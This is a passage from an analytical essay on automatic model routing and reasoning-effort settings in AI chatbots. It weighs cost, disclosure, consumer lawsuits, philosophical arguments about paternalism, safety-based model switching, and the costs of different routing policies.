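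It also matters who gets the savings. If a provider halves the reasoning per answer, subscribers get much of the benefit if they can then ask twice as many questions. If their message allowance stays the same, the provider keeps the money.

The companies themselves have the best evidence. A randomised trial of a lower default would show its effect on errors, waiting times, return visits and computing costs. If the trial showed that the lower default saved money but increased errors and did not make users any happier, and the company adopted it anyway, cost would be the likely reason. OpenAI presumably has such figures for its cuts to thinking time in early 2026, but it has not published them.

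### Disclosure and consumer law

The most useful disclosure would be a label on each answer showing the model, the effort level and the reason for any automatic switch, such as a usage limit. Subscribers could also see the number of reasoning tokens, as developers already do. This would reveal much less to competitors than publishing the reasoning. When a provider changes what "High" means, it could announce the date and the average change in token use and accuracy, so users know to recheck work that depends on that setting.

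Labels and counts still require trust in the provider. Cai and colleagues suggest running models in a secure part of the processor that can prove which software and model it is using. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, this lowered total output by less than 3%, although the first token took 16% longer to arrive. Such a system could in principle also confirm the effort setting, but not whether a particular question needed that much reasoning.

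Several American lawsuits bear on undisclosed changes to AI services. The most relevant is a proposed class action filed in June 2026 against Perplexity, an AI search company. The plaintiffs allege that Perplexity sharply reduced access to a research feature for subscribers paying $20 a month and rerouted queries to less capable models without adequate disclosure (Daily Journal, *Perplexity sued over alleged cuts to premium AI subscription benefits*, 2026). They also accuse the company of making the cuts partway through fixed-term subscriptions (Konnath, *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim*, 2026).

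Two suits against Anthropic are less direct. *Kahn v Anthropic PBC* (2026) accuses the company of misleading marketing of its Claude Max plans, over how much use subscribers get rather than which model answers. The claims were unproven and no court had certified a class when The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage on its $200 Claude Max* appeared. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (2026) describes a complaint alleging that Anthropic charged full price in March and April 2026 while faults weakened Claude Code's reasoning and allowances ran out faster than expected.

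These allegations do not establish that undisclosed switching is unlawful. The Perplexity and Kahn complaints both compare what the company delivered with what it had advertised. A similar claim over ChatGPT's fallback would probably be harder to bring, because OpenAI warns that another model may take over, though it does not name the model.

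## Whether automatic routing is paternalistic

A router can be objectionable even when it saves the provider no money. A user who selects a fast answer and gets a slow one may feel that the choice was theirs to make, even if the provider meant well. Philosophers call this kind of interference paternalism and disagree about when it is acceptable.

### What counts as paternalism

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* that one party acts paternalistically towards another if it interferes with their liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because it believes this will make them better off or promote their interests or values. Interference can lack a person's consent without going against their wishes, since they may not know it has happened. People whose messages pass through a router often don't know.

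Hausman (2018), in *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism*, uses a broader definition, under which a government policy is paternalistic if it aims to replace a person's judgement with the policy-maker's, for that person's benefit, on a matter that is properly the person's to decide. Paternalism in this sense need not reduce anyone's freedom. In one of his examples, a student refuses to help another with a mathematics problem because she thinks the other student would be better off solving it alone. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that gave hints when the user wanted an answer would be paternalistic.

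Paternalism can be soft or hard. John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to step onto a damaged bridge when nobody can warn him in a language he understands. A soft paternalist would stop him only to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him cross if he does. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knows. If a user wants a fast answer from an AI system, a soft paternalist would tell them that the slow answer is more often right and then respect their choice, while a hard paternalist would sometimes refuse to give the fast answer.

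Dworkin also separates mistakes about means from disagreements about ends. Someone who selects Instant for a question about medicines because they think it is just as accurate has made a factual mistake, but if they know it is less accurate and would still rather not wait, they have different priorities. A "weak" paternalist would interfere only with the mistake.

### Applying the test to routers

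The table applies Dworkin's conditions to several kinds of switch.

| Switch | Interferes with the user's choice | Without consent | For the user's own good | Paternalistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By a router with an override | Barely, if the override works | Only if the user did not choose the router | Usually | Probably not |
| By a router with no override | Yes, if it replaces a setting the user selected | Yes | If the aim is a better or quicker answer | Yes, if that is the aim |
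| To save the provider money | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| To keep the user safe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| To keep other people safe | Yes | Yes | No | No |

An override protects the user's choice only if they notice the switch in time. By the time they notice, they may have already waited a minute for reasoning they didn't want, or acted on a fast answer, in which case requesting a slower one helps little.

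It is less clear whether a provider interferes with anyone by leaving out a control. Dworkin describes a father who doubts that one of his children can handle money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling to spend on the child's behalf. The child had no legal claim to the money, so the father does not seem to have limited the child's liberty. Similarly, a free user who was never offered a choice of model has a weaker complaint than a subscriber who selected Instant and got something else.

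A switch made to save money isn't paternalistic, because it isn't meant to benefit the user. That doesn't make it more acceptable, and a provider that says such a switch is for the user's good is misleading them. Providers make many switches for mixed reasons. When OpenAI shortened thinking times in January 2026, it cited users' preference for faster responses, but shorter reasoning also costs less. Hausman mentions that one possible test for such cases is whether the policy-maker would have done the same if benefiting people had been the only reason. Only OpenAI could say whether it would have shortened thinking times if reasoning were free.

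### Steering that leaves the choice open

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend what they call libertarian paternalism. They cite evidence that people often choose badly by their own standards, and argue that the designer of a cafeteria or a pension form can't avoid steering people, because any way of presenting options influences what they pick. They conclude that the designer should steer people towards what those people themselves want, and leave every option open and easy to reach.

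This is a good argument for choosing a default carefully. ChatGPT has to use some amount of reasoning when the user hasn't set one, and a fast default influences users just as a slow one does. The argument supports a hidden router less well. A cafeteria manager who puts the fruit at eye level still lets customers choose their food, but a hidden router sets the amount of reasoning for users, who may not know there were other options.

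Thaler and Sunstein say their proposals make people "better off, as judged by themselves". Sugden (2016) argues in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two meanings of this phrase. Sometimes it refers to what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Nobody can observe such choices, so in practice the planner decides what they would be. At other times it refers to preferences that people really have but don't always act on. In one of Thaler and Sunstein's examples, Thaler took away a bowl of cashews before dinner and his guests thanked him.

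A router that gives someone a slow answer because any well-informed person would want one is relying on a hypothetical preference. If the user had told it to take its time over medical questions, even when they got impatient, it would be following a preference they actually held. Sugden doubts that people want this kind of restraint as often as Thaler and Sunstein suggest, and proposes counting how many use tools that restrain their own choices. In a later reply to Sunstein, Sugden cites a British betting firm whose "panic button" let gamblers lock themselves out of their accounts. About 3,000 of its 2.7 million online users, or one in 900, were locking their accounts each week. A chatbot provider could offer a similar lock on fast answers and count how many people used it.

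Sugden also doubts that people always have a settled preference for the planner to discover. In an example he takes from Sunstein, a patient wants an operation when the doctor stresses its benefits but not when the doctor stresses its risks, so the doctor can't use the patient's own judgement to decide which to stress. The same problem arises with the loss-averse user described earlier. They keep whichever setting they start with, so their behaviour seems to confirm either default.

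In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, Hausman (2022) agrees that people lack the stable preferences that Thaler and Sunstein's standard requires. In his earlier paper, he argues that policy-makers instead rely on rough common knowledge about what is good for people, such as that health usually matters more than sweets. This knowledge can support a general policy but is often wrong about individuals. For example, a man who has just lost his job may need the comfort of a slice of chocolate cake more than fruit.

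A provider can similarly be confident that a right answer about a drug is usually worth a minute's wait, but it doesn't know which user is only writing a quiz. The user's goal is easier to identify than in the case of diet, because nearly everyone who asks a factual question wants a correct answer. But the provider still has to guess how long the user would wait for one.

### Control over one's own thinking

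Leaving every option open may not be enough to respect a person's autonomy. Collins (2018), in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, quotes an essay in which Hausman and another philosopher, Brynn Welch, distinguish freedom, which concerns the alternatives a person has, from autonomy, which concerns how far they control their own evaluations and deliberation. A default hardly affects freedom, but if it works through inertia, the outcome partly reflects the designer's tactics instead of the person's own view of the options.

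Hausman and Welch think hidden influence can be worse than open coercion. A driver who resents the seat belt law still decides to obey it. Someone who brushes their teeth because of a subliminal television message has lost some control over their thinking, and such messages would be easy to abuse.

They do accept influence that nobody can avoid, and they see less of a threat where people would have chosen just as badly without the nudge. They also approve of measures such as cooling-off periods and required choices, which counteract poor thinking without favouring an option. But they maintain that deliberate influence, unlike accidental influence, imposes one person's will on another.

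Their objection applies more clearly to a default or a "recommended" label than to a router. A label may influence how the user thinks about waiting, but a router makes the choice before the user has thought about it. A hidden router is therefore closer to Hausman's broader idea of replacing someone's judgement.

Telling users about the influence answers part of the objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several degrees of openness. A "Thinking" label shows that a switch has happened, and adding "because this looks like a medical question" explains its purpose. A provider could also admit that it relies on people's tendency to leave settings alone. The entry cites a 2014 study of end-of-life care in which a default had just as much effect when people knew about it, so a provider might lose little by being open.

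Dworkin suggests that a hidden nudge limits a person's autonomy if knowing about it would lead them to reject it and stop it from working. By that standard, a router that users would happily keep after learning about it does not limit their autonomy, even if they have never noticed it.

### Choosing to let the system decide

Some people would rather not set the amount of reasoning. Sunstein (2014) argues in *Choosing Not to Choose* that declining to choose is itself a choice, and that an institution may be acting paternalistically if it makes such people choose. He calls this "choice-requiring paternalism". In his view, whether a person should choose or delegate depends largely on how burdensome the decision is and how much harm errors would do.

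For a reasoning setting, delegation is worth it when

cost of deciding > extra errors the system makes × cost of each error

Suppose choosing a setting takes five seconds, which costs 2.5 cents at 30 cents a minute, and the router chooses wrongly 5 percentage points more often than the user would. If each wrong choice costs 31.5 cents, as needless reasoning did in the earlier example, the router's extra errors cost about 1.6 cents per request, so the user should delegate. The man with the ibuprofen would lose $9.69 from a wrong choice, so the extra errors would cost him about 48 cents per request, and he should set the reasoning himself.

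Sunstein's argument depends on people having chosen to delegate. A ChatGPT user who considered Auto, Fast and Thinking and picked Auto had consented to routing, but a user who had never opened the menu had not, even though both got the same service. And a user who agrees to routing meant to find the best answer has not necessarily agreed to routing that gives them a worse one to save the provider money.

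Sugden argues that Sunstein calls too many things paternalistic, including satellite navigation devices. If the word covers everything people voluntarily use for advice, it loses any useful meaning. This seems right, and it counts against calling Auto paternalistic. A person who asks a device for directions and can ignore them has lost no control, and neither has a user who knowingly picks Auto and can turn it off.

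People may still want to choose for themselves. Sunstein asked people about "predictive shopping", in which a company uses data on their past choices to predict what they will buy. Most preferred to choose actively. An unwanted purchase is worse than an unwanted minute of reasoning, so more people might accept a router. Sunstein also values choosing as a way to learn and to develop one's own preferences. This benefit is smaller for reasoning settings, since users often can't tell what the extra reasoning added.

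### The case for removing the fast option

Conly (2013) argues in *Against Autonomy* that people's choices about their own lives deserve much less protection, because people reason so badly that their free choices often defeat their own goals. If a friend mistook antifreeze for a sports drink and refused to listen, she would pull his arm away before he drank it. She thinks many ordinary choices, such as smoking, are essentially similar. In her view, nudging gives "the worst of both worlds" because it manipulates people and still lets them choose badly.

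Conly sets four tests for justified coercion. It must advance people's own long-term goals, work in practice, bring more benefits than costs, and be the most efficient way to get the result. Suppose a provider removed the fast option for all questions about medicines. This would serve most people's long-term goals, since most want to stay healthy. But it might not work, because an impatient user could disguise the question or go to another chatbot. Conly similarly doubts a proposal to stop people in New York buying soda with food stamps, because they could still pay cash.

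In the earlier example, moving 1,000 questions to the slow model costs $315 in waiting and computing and adds 200 right answers. If a right answer is worth $50 to someone about to take a medicine and 50 cents to anyone else, the policy pays for itself if as few as 22 of the 1,000 people are about to take one. It might be more efficient to show the fast answer immediately and correct it when the slow one is ready, although some people would act on the first answer without waiting for the second.

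Conly's clearest example of successful paternalism is New York's ban on artificial trans fats in restaurants. After a voluntary campaign failed, the ban cut the share of restaurants using them from 50% to less than 2%, and the food tasted no worse. Routing that takes away fast answers is more like restricting soda, because users would miss them. Conly counts the loss of a pleasure against a policy. She would also keep paternalism out of marriage and careers, because outsiders know too little about what will make a particular person happy. Outsiders also know too little about how much a particular user's time is worth to that user.

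Her argument also concerns laws passed by elected governments. A company has no electoral mandate, and it may profit from the choices it makes for people. Someone who agrees with Conly about cigarettes could therefore still object to OpenAI deciding how long users wait. However, customers can leave a company far more easily than citizens can escape a law.

### What users know about reasoning

Conly points out that most people accept the need for prescriptions, because patients often can't judge a drug even after reading about it. The case for overriding users' reasoning settings is stronger if users are in a similar position. The Decoder says that even people who know about the different models often can't tell which one suits a question, but it cites no study.

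Users might be unable to predict when reasoning will help or to recognise the better answer afterwards. There is little direct evidence on either. Their predictions are unlikely to be good, since even models are often poor at predicting this from a task description.

Experts can often recognise the better of two answers when they see them side by side. In June 2025, OpenAI reported that expert reviewers consistently preferred o3-pro, a version of its o3 model that reasons for longer, to o3 itself in every category tested, including science, programming and writing help. They also rated o3-pro higher for accuracy and clarity. But both models reasoned before answering, and ordinary users usually see only one answer and may know little about the subject. Confident writing may also mislead them, as it did the automatic grader of medical answers described earlier.

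A provider could test whether users can predict when longer reasoning will improve an answer and whether they can recognize the better answer. It would ask users for a prediction, show them a fast and a slow answer without labels, and check their predictions and preferences against an answer key. The results would need a baseline. If longer reasoning helps with only 10% of questions, someone who always predicts that it won't help will be right 90% of the time, so users who are right 80% of the time have not shown much skill.

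Without such tests, a preference for speed is hard to interpret. Suppose a subscriber values a right answer at $5, and waiting for the slow answer costs her 28.5 cents. If she thinks the slow answer is only 2 percentage points more likely to be right, the extra accuracy seems worth 10 cents to her, so she chooses the fast answer. If the true difference is 20 points, the extra accuracy is worth $1, and her choice has cost her about 70 cents. Her preference reflects a mistaken belief about accuracy, even though she values her time reasonably.

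A soft paternalist would tell her the true figure. If she still chose the fast answer, that would be much better evidence of what she wants. According to The Decoder, OpenAI told WIRED that feedback showed Free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. Unless those users knew how often reasoning would have corrected an answer, their feedback is stronger evidence that they liked the service than that it served them well.

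The Decoder also criticises ChatGPT's "Answer now" button, which cuts reasoning short, and argues that anyone who wants a good answer should never use it. That goes too far, because the button protects users when the router overestimates a question's difficulty. A user who sees the model spending a minute on a trivial question has good reason to press it.

### Safety switching in ChatGPT

The clearest case of paternalistic routing in ChatGPT is based mainly on a conversation's topic rather than its difficulty. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that could move a conversation to another model when it touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the new model would be either a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed to handle such conversations with extra care. He compared this to sending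 harder questions to a reasoning model.

The system decided separately for each message, and any switch was temporary. If someone using GPT-4o asked for a recipe, mentioned that it was their late mother's favourite, and then asked about oven temperatures, only the second message might go to the other model. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, but the statement includes no promise to announce a switch and no mention of a way to decline one.

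Turley was responding to "strong reactions" from users of GPT-4o, a model many people were already attached to. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that when GPT-5 first replaced it in August 2025, a Reddit user wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression, and the post got 10,000 upvotes. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back. For users like this one, safety switching replaced their chosen model just when they most wanted it.

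Some of the anger may have been about the replacement model more than the switching. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry cites experiments in which people objected to a nudge when it served a political cause they opposed and accepted it when it served their own. Users might have accepted automatic switching to a model they liked. But they had selected one model and received another without agreeing to it, so their complaint doesn't depend on whether GPT-4o was a good model.

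If OpenAI's reason was the user's own welfare, safety switching meets all of Dworkin's conditions for paternalism, but it could still be acceptable. Hausman argues that outsiders can be confident, even without knowing the right choice, that a person in a rage or panic will choose less wisely. A soft paternalist could therefore support a temporary switch for someone in acute distress. The same reasoning does not cover someone who calmly mentions a death years ago, although that is also a sensitive topic.

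Mistaken switches may be common because acute distress is rare. Suppose that 1,000 of every million messages come from people in acute distress, and that the system detects 900 of them but also flags 1% of all other messages. It will switch 9,990 messages unnecessarily, and 92% of all switches will affect people who are not in acute distress. Philosophers call a measure impure paternalism when it interferes with more people than it protects. With these figures, switching does more good than harm if helping one person in distress outweighs annoying 11 others. Many people would accept that trade if the other model handles distress better.

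OpenAI soon changed which model received these messages. On 3 October 2025, it updated GPT-5 Instant with guidance from mental health experts. OpenAI stated that Instant now handled signs of distress as well as GPT-5 Thinking, and that sensitive conversations would go to Instant when the user had selected Auto or a model without reasoning, so that helpful responses would arrive more quickly. The announcement gave no test results, but the change makes sense, since someone in distress may find a long silence hard to bear. It also shows that a safety switch doesn't have to add reasoning, since by OpenAI's account the faster model had learned to respond just as well.

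When automatic routing ended for free users that December, the change also ended the routing of distressed users, according to The Decoder. OpenAI justified this by citing GPT-5.2 Instant's better scores on safety tests. These messages had already been going to an Instant model since October, so the move to a newer one probably took away little protection, provided those scores reflect how the new model responds to real people.

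OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, which ended the dispute over routing messages away from it. Retiring a model limits users more than routing does, because they can no longer choose it for any message. That alone doesn't make the retirement paternalistic, since a company may retire a model for reasons unrelated to its users' welfare.

OpenAI kept safety switching when it ended automatic switching from Instant for Plus and Pro subscribers in September 2026. Subscribers therefore decide how long ordinary answers take, but OpenAI can still overrule their choice of model on safety grounds. This division has a reasonable basis, because an unnecessarily fast answer to an ordinary question usually does little harm, while a bad response to someone in crisis could contribute to a death. OpenAI may also want to protect itself from lawsuits and bad publicity, which would not be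 a paternalistic motive.

Before safety switching began, Platformer argued that AI companies should give users control and, where they can't, be open about what the system does. Naming the model only when the user asks isn't open enough, since few people will ask about a switch they haven't noticed. Announcing that a user seems distressed could embarrass or upset them, but a small label with the model's name on every answer would avoid that.

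The user's age matters too. Mill thought that anyone who interferes with a competent adult for that adult's own good must justify it, but that with a child, those who object to the interference must justify their objection. Similarly, OpenAI's rules for model behaviour treat teenagers differently, putting prevention and early intervention first when there are credible signs of risk. A switch that an adult could fairly resent may therefore be appropriate for a 14-year-old, if the system can tell teenagers from adults.

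### Switches that protect other people

A provider may also switch models because a request could help someone harm others. This is not paternalism, because it restricts the user to protect other people. Even Mill, who opposed coercing adults for their own good, allowed coercion to prevent harm to others.

Claude Opus 5 has safeguards that refuse some cybersecurity requests. Anthropic says developers can have refused requests passed automatically to another model, and for cybersecurity it recommends the older Claude Opus 4.8. Developers agree to this by turning the feature on, but their users may never hear about it. Those users are still better off than with a refusal if the older model can answer safely.

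Letting users override a switch to a different model makes sense when the switch protects only them. If a grieving adult insists on talking to another model, any harm falls mainly on that adult. An override would defeat the purpose of a switch that protects other people, because anyone planning harm would use it. But such a switch will also affect honest users, such as a security engineer testing her employer's systems. Letting her prove who she is would help her without giving everyone an override.

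The provider also has a reason to keep some details private, since knowing exactly what triggers the safeguard would help people avoid it. Naming the model that answered reveals much less, and it would let the engineer check the older model's work more carefully, which she had no reason to do while she thought the newer one had written it.

One message can raise both concerns, such as when someone in despair threatens to hurt a relative. The danger to the relative is enough to justify a switch, so the provider doesn't have to show that the user is too distressed to decide for themselves.

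## Ways to divide the decision between user and system

The user knows how much a right answer matters and how much a delay would hurt, while the provider knows more about when reasoning helps, so it is sensible to give each of them part of the decision. Economists who study pensions have worked out when people should have to choose for themselves and when they should get a default, and some of their theory applies to reasoning settings.

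### When forcing a choice beats a default

*Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) studied an American company that used active choice, a design with no advertised default. Until November 1997, the company required new employees to state on a form, within 30 days, whether they wanted to join its pension plan. Staff reported that only 5% failed to return the form. Enrolment soon after hiring was 28 percentage points higher than among later employees, who had to sign up on their own initiative. They took about 30 months to reach a similar pattern of saving.

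In the model that Carroll and colleagues built, employees lose money as long as their default savings rate differs from the rate that suits them. The effort of changing it varies from day to day, so it can make sense to wait for a less busy day, but some people keep putting it off. Forcing a choice ends the delay but makes people decide on busy days too. In the model, forcing a choice is worthwhile when people procrastinate badly and need different rates. When people procrastinate little, the best default is in the middle if they need similar rates and at one end of the range if they need very different ones. A default at one end suits some people and is bad enough for others that they change it quickly.

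Users can put off changing a standing effort level for months, as they can with a pension rate, but they can't put off the choice for a message they are sending now. Asking once about the standing level takes a few seconds. Asking before every message takes five seconds and costs 2.5 cents each time, or $25 per 1,000 messages. The pension result therefore supports asking people once. They should preferably have tried both kinds of answer first, because active choice had little effect in the search engine experiment among people who hadn't tried the alternative.

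A default at one end of the range also works only if the people it doesn't suit notice. Users notice when they have to wait, so slow answers are a better candidate for the default than fast ones.

Carroll and colleagues also point out that employees know roughly how much they want to save but much less about how to invest. They suggest requiring employees to choose a contribution rate while keeping a default investment. An AI system could similarly ask users how much they mind waiting and how serious a mistake would be, then judge whether a particular question needs reasoning.

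### What keeping a default reveals

A user who never moves the slider may be content, busy or unaware of it. In *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, Goldin and Reck (2020) describe people as changing a default only if

value of the best option − value of the default > γ

where γ is the apparent cost of switching. Only a share π of γ is a real cost to the person. If they simply forgot about the setting, π is 0, and if the effort would truly have been a burden, π is 1. Their choices can reveal γ but not π. Goldin and Reck show that forcing a choice is the best policy when π is low enough and the worst when it is high enough. In the pension plan they analysed, the dividing line was about 8% of the apparent cost, or $160 for the median employee.

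For a single message, we can estimate the real cost of switching. The man with the ibuprofen would gain $9.69 from the slow answer, so if he keeps the fast default, switching appears to cost him at least that much. If switching would take five seconds, worth 2.5 cents, the real cost is less than 0.3% of the apparent one, and he would benefit from being made to choose. Someone checking the year of a film would only lose the 2.5 cents by being made to choose.

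A provider could therefore ask "quick or careful?" only on certain topics. Asking on every medicine question would be worth the interruption if just three people in 1,000 were in the man's position and chose the careful answer. By the earlier estimate, giving everyone the slow answer is worthwhile only if 22 in 1,000 are in his position. But he might choose "quick" because he thinks it is equally accurate. Goldin and Reck find that such mistakes weaken the case for active choice. If only half of the people in his position chose well, there would have to be six of them in every 1,000 for the question to be worthwhile.

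### Controls in use

| Control | What it asks of the user | Mistake it corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Effort slider | To predict how much reasoning the work needs | A default that doesn't suit the user |
| One-message choice | To notice that this message is different | A standing level that doesn't suit one message |
| Phrase in the request | To mention the stakes or the hurry | Missing information about what the user needs |
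| Button that ends reasoning early | To judge that the wait is too long | Over-routing |
| Retry | To doubt the answer | Under-routing |
| Answer that begins during reasoning | To read to the end | Time lost waiting |
| Administrator's setting | Nothing | Choices that don't suit the employer |
| Spending cap | To set a total in advance | Runaway cost |

OpenAI suggests keeping its slider low for everyday questions and raising it for planning, research, writing, coding and decisions that need more thought. This advice is practical because users can recognise the kind of task more easily than they can judge a question's difficulty.

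A setting that stays in place can cause new mistakes. According to *Flash Answers*, a help page from the French company Mistral, its chatbot's fast setting stays on for the rest of the conversation unless the user turns it off. Someone who uses it to check a date and then asks about a clause in their lease will get a fast answer to both. A choice that applies to only one message avoids this, but TechRadar's *I found a hidden ChatGPT setting* reports that nothing on the screen of ChatGPT's iPhone app shows that the option exists.

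Users can say in the request itself how much reasoning they want, which requires no new control but doesn't always work. One person in the OpenAI user forum thread *Can't turn off GPT-5 Thinking Mini* describes regenerating or editing a message three times and telling the model not to think, without success.

The wording of the user's request also matters. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen3-14B, 500 exam questions and cut off its reasoning at 512 tokens. Asking it to reason concisely and put a usable answer first raised accuracy from 59.7% to 63.5%. Prompts that gave a token limit worked less well, and the model barely adjusted to the number. On a set of science questions, raising the stated limit from 512 to 16,384 tokens increased its typical reasoning length only from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925. A user in a hurry is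 therefore better off asking for a quick answer than specifying a length.

Google's Gemini has an "Answer now" button for ending long reasoning, but reports disagree about which model then answers. Android Central's *Gemini is rolling out a new button* says that Gemini keeps the same model, while Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Adds "Answer Now" Button To Gemini App* (2026) quotes a Google vice-president as saying that the answer comes from the faster 3 Flash model. If Flash starts from scratch, the time the user has already waited is wasted.

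If the same model answers from its unfinished reasoning, the accuracy lost depends on when the user presses the button. On the exam questions, Carlon and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B scored 50.4% with no reasoning, 60.0% when stopped at 512 tokens, 70.8% at 2,048, 76.6% at 8,192 and 76.8% when it finished naturally. Pressing early can therefore reduce accuracy substantially, while pressing late barely changes it, but the user can't easily tell which point the model has reached.

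ChatGPT also let users add instructions while the model was reasoning and retry a finished answer, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*. Adding an instruction helps when the model has misunderstood the task, whereas stopping the reasoning early would only produce the wrong answer sooner.

If a system starts answering while it is still reasoning, as GPT-6 can, some of the wait becomes useful. In the earlier example, the slow answer takes 57 seconds longer. If the user spends 30 of those seconds reading a useful first part, the remaining wait costs 13.5 cents. The slow answer is then worthwhile once a right answer is worth about 83 cents, down from $1.58.

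An administrator may know the stakes of the work better than the provider. A clinic manager, for instance, could limit staff to models that have done well on medical questions. But the same rule would apply to low-stakes requests, such as a doctor asking for help with the holiday rota.

Usage caps limit the total but don't improve decisions about how much reasoning each request gets. OpenAI lets some Plus and Pro subscribers use their ChatGPT allowance in other companies' apps, with a separate limit for each app. Subscribers must opt in separately to spend purchased credits. These controls protect a subscriber from an app that reasons too much, though trivial requests could still use up the limit before an important one arrives.

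### Routers that learn what a user wants

Some researchers are trying to build the user's priorities into the router. The method in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) takes two weights from the user, one for quality and one for cost, and trains the router to maximise

quality weight × quality − cost weight × cost

One router can then serve people with different priorities, which a single threshold cannot do. Zeng, Tang and Ding (2026), in *Learning to Route LLMs from Implicit Cost-Performance Preferences via Meta-Learning*, object that users often don't know what an abstract setting will do. Their router instead shows a new user answers from a large and a small model, with the prices, and the user picks the one they prefer. After a few choices, it estimates how the user weighs quality against price and applies that estimate to later requests.

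This way of asking is attractive, but it depends on users recognising the better answer. Take the subscriber from the previous section, who values a right answer at $5 but underestimates how much reasoning helps. She would keep choosing the fast answer, which would train the router to treat her as someone who cares little about accuracy. Her priorities also change with the request, so a trade-off learned from questions about films may be wrong for questions about medicines.

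Much of the evidence also comes from simulated users. Zeng and colleagues trained their router on simulated preferences, and *PersonalizedRouter* (2025) introduces a test with over 1,000 simulated users and ten models. A simulated user always knows what it prefers, so these tests can't show how well the routers would work for someone like the subscriber. As a safeguard, the method in *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (2026) learns preferences during use and lowers cost only while it meets a required level of satisfaction with high probability, though users can be satisfied with wrong answers.

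*e1* (Kleinman, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a division that requires less of the user. The user sets a fraction, and the model aims for that fraction of its average reasoning length on the question. At a setting of one half, a question that normally takes 400 tokens would get about 200, and one that takes 8,000 would get about 4,000. The user decides how much to shorten the reasoning, and the model adjusts for difficulty. On mathematics problems, the trained models matched the original models' accuracy with reasoning 1.9 to 3.7 times shorter.

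### Comparing the policies

The table uses the earlier hypothetical example of 1,000 requests, 100 of them hard, where the fast model gets 40% of the hard ones right and the slow model gets 85%. In this example, both models do equally well on the easy requests, and each slow run costs the usual extra 31.5 cents. The last three columns add this extra cost to the cost of wrong answers, for three possible values of a right answer. They exclude the time users spend deciding.

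| Policy | Wrong answers on hard requests | Slow runs | Total cost at $1 | Total cost at $5 | Total cost at $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 60 | 0 | $60 | $300 | $6,000 |
| Always slow | 15 | 1,000 | $330 | $390 | $1,815 |
| Automatic | 24 | 170 | $78 | $174 | $2,454 |
| Fast default; users switch for 10 hard and 9 easy requests | 55.5 | 19 | $61 | $283 | $5,556 |
| Automatic; users rescue half the misses | 19.5 | 180 | $57 + $19.50 = $76 | $154 | $2,007 |

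Automatic routing with an override is the best policy from about $1.41 to $57 per right answer. Most of the benefit comes from the router. At $5 per right answer, the override saves another $20, but only if users notice half of the misses, which is optimistic for questions about a rash or a lease.

When each error costs more than $57, always using the slow model is cheaper than automatic routing with an override, because the 4.5 additional errors under routing cost more than the 820 slow runs it saves.

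The effect of a long wait depends on what the user does in the meantime. If the slow answer takes ten minutes longer and the user does nothing else while waiting, always giving the fast answer is the cheapest policy until a right answer is worth almost $13. If the user loses nothing by waiting, a slow run costs 3 cents, and always giving the slow answer is the best policy once a right answer is worth more than about $5.50. People don't always dislike the wait. Participants in *Watching AI Think* (2026) tended to see a chatbot's thinking time as a sign of effort, and some said they trusted it more. That could make reasoning easier to accept, but it could also make a slow wrong answer more convincing.

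A poor router can be worse than none. If it chose its 170 slow runs at random, it would catch only 17 of the hard requests and leave about 52 wrong answers. At $5 per right answer, the total would be $315, against $300 for running every request fast and $283 for a fast default with a few users switching. This is a realistic concern, since none of the six commercial routers in the test described earlier beat a random choice.

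Expert users can match a good router. Suppose they start with the fast model and switch for 90 of the hard requests and 10 of the easy ones. At $5 per right answer, the total cost falls to $129. But if they spend five seconds on every message deciding whether to switch, that adds $25, for a total of $154, the same as automatic routing with an override. They do better than that only if they decide in less than five seconds.

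### Matching the arrangement to the work

The best design for casual chat is probably automatic reasoning with a visible label, a retry button and a button to end the wait. Always answering fast would do about as well for most questions because they are worth so little, but a few are worth much more. If five of the 100 hard requests are worth $100 each and the other 95 are worth $1 each, and the router misses both kinds equally often, always answering fast costs $357 and automatic routing with an override costs $173. Free users reportedly used ChatGPT less when it had a router, so a provider should also try showing a useful first answer while the system reasons. For medicines and other risky topics, the provider could ask whether the user wants a careful answer.

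Professionals usually have more to lose from an error and can often do other work while they wait. A high default suits them, with an option to lower it for a single message when they have a quick question. A lawyer can have the model reason at length about a contract while she answers emails, then ask for a fast answer when she only needs a synonym. Her employer could set a minimum effort level for contract reviews but should let her choose a higher one.

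Developers can often check answers automatically, so they don't have to guess the right effort level. Sun and colleagues tested a policy of running each task at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only if a check showed that the first attempt had failed. Across eight models and four benchmarks, this solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest effort. The median saving was 25.3% on contest mathematics and 41.5% on science questions. On a set of terminal tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 83.0% to 88.6% and its cost fell by 17.4%, but the policy raised costs for four of the eight models.

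The comparison somewhat overstates the policy's benefit, because the policy allows a second attempt at failed tasks. But using the highest effort alone isn't a safe choice either. When Sun and colleagues moved GPT-5.6 Sol from high to extra high on the terminal tasks, it solved five new ones and failed eight it had solved before, though with one run per task some of this is chance. Developers with no reliable way to check results should test a sample of their own tasks and set the effort for each type of task, with a spending cap in case an agent gets stuck.

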